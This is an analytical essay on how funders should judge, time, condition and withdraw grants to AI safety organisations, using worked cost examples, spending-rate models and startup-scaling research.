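An organisation's behaviour can show whether more staff would help. The signs below follow from the causes of increasing and diminishing returns, but no study has tested how well they predict what an AI safety organisation does with a larger grant.

| What to look at | Held back by its size | Saturated | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Much of it goes on accounts, visas and servers | Much of it goes on meetings and supervision | Nothing obvious takes it up, but little gets finished |
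| Projects | A good project has stalled for lack of one skill | The newest projects are clearly worse than the older ones | Projects stall for a different reason each time, or nobody uses the results |
| Recruitment | Strong candidates want to join but there is no money for them | Posts stay empty although there is money | Strong candidates decline and good staff leave |
| Spending | The organisation spends what it planned and has a costed list of what comes next | Reserves build up, or costs rise faster than research | The organisation asks for more but cannot say what would change |

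Each of these signs can mislead. Researchers may also spend their days on accounts because an organisation is badly run, and a director who wants a bigger grant has a reason to blame delays on a shortage of staff. The most direct check is to pay for what the organisation seems to lack and see whether its work improves.

Suppose eight researchers each lose one day a week to administration. Together they lose the time of 1.6 full-time researchers, which costs $400,000 a year at $250,000 each. If an operations manager costing $200,000 takes over the work and the researchers finish more projects, administration was limiting their output. If they don't finish more, the funder has spent $200,000 rather than several million to find out that administration wasn't the limit. A funder can test a stalled project in the same way. If the project lacks engineering, an engineer on a six-month contract should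 get it moving.

To judge whether an organisation can use more money, a funder should look at its most recent work separately from its whole record, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI. The funder can also ask the director to list the next five projects in order, with costs, before saying how large the grant will be. If the fourth and fifth are vague, the organisation is probably near the limit of what it can use for now.

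Comparing a struggling организation with other small groups helps to show whether it is weak or just too small. If several groups of eight people do good work in the same field on similar budgets, size is a poor explanation for one that does not. Size is a more plausible explanation if every group of eight struggles and the larger ones do well, although the better groups may have found it easier to grow.

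An organisation can also be saturated in one respect and too small in another. A group with twelve junior researchers, two supervisors and no operations staff cannot make good use of more juniors, but might gain a great deal from a third supervisor. The funder should then pay for that post without increasing the rest of the budget.

### Giving now or later

Coefficient Giving claims that money today is worth more than money in two years, partly because it expects donations from newly wealthy donors. It wants organisations to grow now so that they can use those donations well when they arrive.

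Smaller donors can act on the same reasoning. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, jefftk (2025) imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. Giving the second $100,000 now would raise this year's funding by 9%, while saving it for next year would raise that year's funding by only 1%.

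These percentages measure the benefit only if the charity has diminishing returns in both years. If it needs $1.5 million to open a laboratory, an extra $100,000 this year achieves very little, and the donor might do better to combine it with next year's money. Early giving is most useful to an organisation that can already use the money to hire.

The argument also depends on the later money arriving. jefftk noted that Anthropic could fail, its shares could take years to reach the market, or its employees could prefer other causes. In a comment on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Michael Dickens recalled FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose owners promised large sums to AI safety before it collapsed in 2022. Dickens thought the fraud was unusual but that the failure of a young, fast-growing, unprofitable company was predictable. An organisation takes the same risk if it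 signs a ten-year lease because it expects new donors.

The main reason to wait is that donors will know more later. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, uses "nearsightedness" to mean the difficulty of seeing far ahead. This difficulty favours later work, because people closer to a danger have a better idea of what is needed. Other considerations favour earlier work. Training researchers increases the number who can work later, a field's direction is easier to change before it has settled, and some research has to proceed one step at a time.

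Waiting produces little information by itself, though. Donors learn whether a team is good mostly because somebody funds it. A donor that saves all its money may learn from other people's grants, but if every donor saves, they will all know little more next year than they do now.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety should spend it. The funder wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, turns out well. This chance is an S-shaped function of how well the field has prepared. In the model, the funder should spend about 25–35% of its capital a year during this decade if AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030, and about 5–15% if that date is 2050.

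Because the curve is S-shaped, the best spending rate depends on how much money the funder has. A rich funder should spend quickly because it can soon reach the steep part of the curve, where preparation does the most good, while a poor funder should save until it can reach that part. Increasing returns can therefore be a reason to give later, unlike the diminishing returns in jefftk's example.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a different model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if advanced AI is coming soon. Its author does not believe the model is correct, and Cook and Corlouer urge readers to enter their own assumptions into theirs. Ignoring interest, a funder that spends 35% of its capital every year has 27% left after three years, while one that spends 5% has 86%. The best rate depends so heavily on the assumptions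 that the models are a weak guide to whether a particular organisation should get its money this year.

### What a deadline does to a pilot

Short AI timelines are usually an argument for giving faster, but they can also be a reason not to expand an uncertain team at all. Suppose the research is useful only if it comes within three years, and hiring takes the first year. A team that expands at once has two working years. Running a one-year pilot first leaves only one, so the research from a good team falls in value from $30 million to $15 million. Assume the expansion still costs $10 million, because most of the money goes to computing equipment and a secure office.

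For the team with a 30% chance of being good, the plan with the $1 million pilot now loses $1.2 million. Expanding at once still loses $1 million, so the funder should do neither. With a ten-year deadline, the pilot takes up only one working year in nine, and the plan is worth $1.6 million.

For a team with a 50% chance of being good, however, expanding at once is worth $5 million under the three-year deadline, while testing it for a year first is worth nothing. Short timelines therefore favour immediately expanding teams that already look good, and weaken the case for funding teams that a funder would want to learn more about first.

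Shorter pilots help teams whose success is uncertain. If a three-month pilot were as informative as a one-year pilot, the team with a 30% chance would be worth testing even with the three-year deadline, for a gain of $1.5 million. Quick funding decisions help in the same way, since a team loses as much working time waiting four months for an answer as it does on a four-month pilot.

### The harm of too much, too soon

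Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, took an American startup's first job advertisement for a manager or salesperson as the sign that it had begun to expand in earnest. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the data covered 6.3 million advertisements from more than 38,000 startups. Startups that began to expand 6 to 12 months after being founded were 20–40% more likely to fail, and Lee and Kim found no evidence that they were more likely to be bought or to go public.

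The startups that expanded early also did less testing of different versions of their products. Lee thinks founders mistake early demand for proof of a sound business, then hire people to sell a product they should still be changing. The figures do not prove that early expansion causes failure, because overconfident founders may both hire too soon and make other mistakes.

Lee and Kim argue that a startup that waits to expand may lose its idea to imitators, while one that expands early may commit itself to the wrong idea. An AI safety nonprofit should welcome others copying its work, so it has less to gain from expanding early than a company does. But its commitments are just as hard to undo, because a director who has hired ten specialists in one method has a motive to keep believing in it.

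Too much money can also harm an organisation whose idea is right. The founders may have to stop doing research to manage people, and new staff may arrive before anyone has time to supervise them. If the organisation later has to dismiss half of them, it may struggle for years to attract good candidates. A funder who is confident about a team but worried that it will grow too fast can promise the full amount and let the director decide when to draw on it.

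### Depending on one funder

An organisation with a single funder can lose all its funding through one person's misjudgement. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it was slow to recognise how progress in AI had increased the returns to technical safety research. It was glad that a smaller fund had supported some of this work in the meantime.

Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees want no more than a minority of their money to come from any one source. This can work like matched funding. If an organisation will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, the foundation that is Coefficient Giving's main partner, each dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving says it can usually find other donors opportunities in AI safety that are 2–5 times as cost-effective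 as Good Ventures' marginal grant. It made this claim while trying to recruit donors, and some of the advantage comes from money that Good Ventures would otherwise have spent elsewhere.

An organisation with increasing returns can lose a lot of output by limiting the share of its budget that comes from one funder. Suppose the invented organisation, whose best size is twelve researchers, can raise $1 million from smaller donors and accepts no more than half its budget from its main funder. It then has $2 million, enough for six researchers and 7.5 units of output a year. If it raised another $750,000 from smaller donors, it could accept another $750,000 from its main funder and reach twelve researchers and 18.6 units. If it can't find those donors, it has to decide whether its independence is worth 11.1 units of research a year. It might accept a higher share from its main funder for two years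 while it keeps looking.

Independence matters more for some organisations than for others. A group that advises governments may lose influence if its money comes from a donor with known political views. For a group that proves theorems, the main danger is a sudden loss of income, and a year's reserves can reduce that danger without a second donor.

### Conditions and length

The studies of science favour longer grants than the studies of venture capital do. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's scientists took four or five years to outperform their peers, but a funder who makes a five-year grant gives up most of the value of being able to stop early.

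A funder can guarantee an organisation's present size and make only its expansion conditional. A hypothetical organisation costs $2.5 million a year with eight researchers and would cost $5.5 million with twenty. Promising the larger budget for three years commits $16.5 million. Promising the smaller one for three years, with expansion after the first year if a review goes well, commits $7.5 million at the start, rising to a total of $13.5 million if the team passes. The existing staff keep their jobs either way, which makes it easier for them to report bad news.

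The conditions should concern whatever the funder is most unsure about. The conditions on Resolution's further $52 million test whether the organisation can use the money, but not whether its research is good. A condition on research quality could be that outside specialists can reproduce a result, or that an AI company has adopted a method. Targets for the number of papers or staff are easier to check, but a director can meet them by splitting one paper into three or hiring people the organisation does not need. The funder and director should also write down at the start what result would persuade them to stop, because people who want to continue can find almost any result encouraging.

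Strictness also has drawbacks. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that founders avoid investors known for closing companies. But investors who promise never to close one tend to choose safer projects, since they can't stop funding a risky one that fails. A funder can ease the problem by being patient with a team even when it is strict about the team's projects. For example, it might stop paying for a failed method and give the same team six months to propose another.

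### Reducing or ending support

How a funder should withdraw depends on why it is withdrawing. If an organisation has grown past its best size, the funder can reduce the grant gradually. Shrinking the invented organisation from twenty researchers to twelve saves $2 million a year and loses 6.4 units of output, whereas an established group yielding 4 units per $1 million would produce 8 units with the same money.

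A partial cut does much more damage to an organisation that still has increasing returns. If the one with twelve researchers loses half of its $3.5 million budget, it can keep only five, and its output falls from 18.6 units to 6.0. A funder who supports two such organisations and has to save $3.5 million would do better to close one than to halve both. Halving both looks fairer, but it would produce about a third less research with the same remaining money.

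An organisation that is losing its only large funder needs notice. Six months' costs are $1.25 million for the group of eight and $2.75 million for the group of twenty, so a funder who pays for an expansion should expect to pay more if it later withdraws. Long notice, such as the two years that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave, may also make researchers more willing to take risks.

The funder should also explain its decision to other donors, with the organisation's consent. If Coefficient Giving stops supporting a group, other donors may assume it judged the work to be bad, when the group may have had enough money or fallen outside a new strategy. The group could then close even though several of those donors would have been glad to support it.
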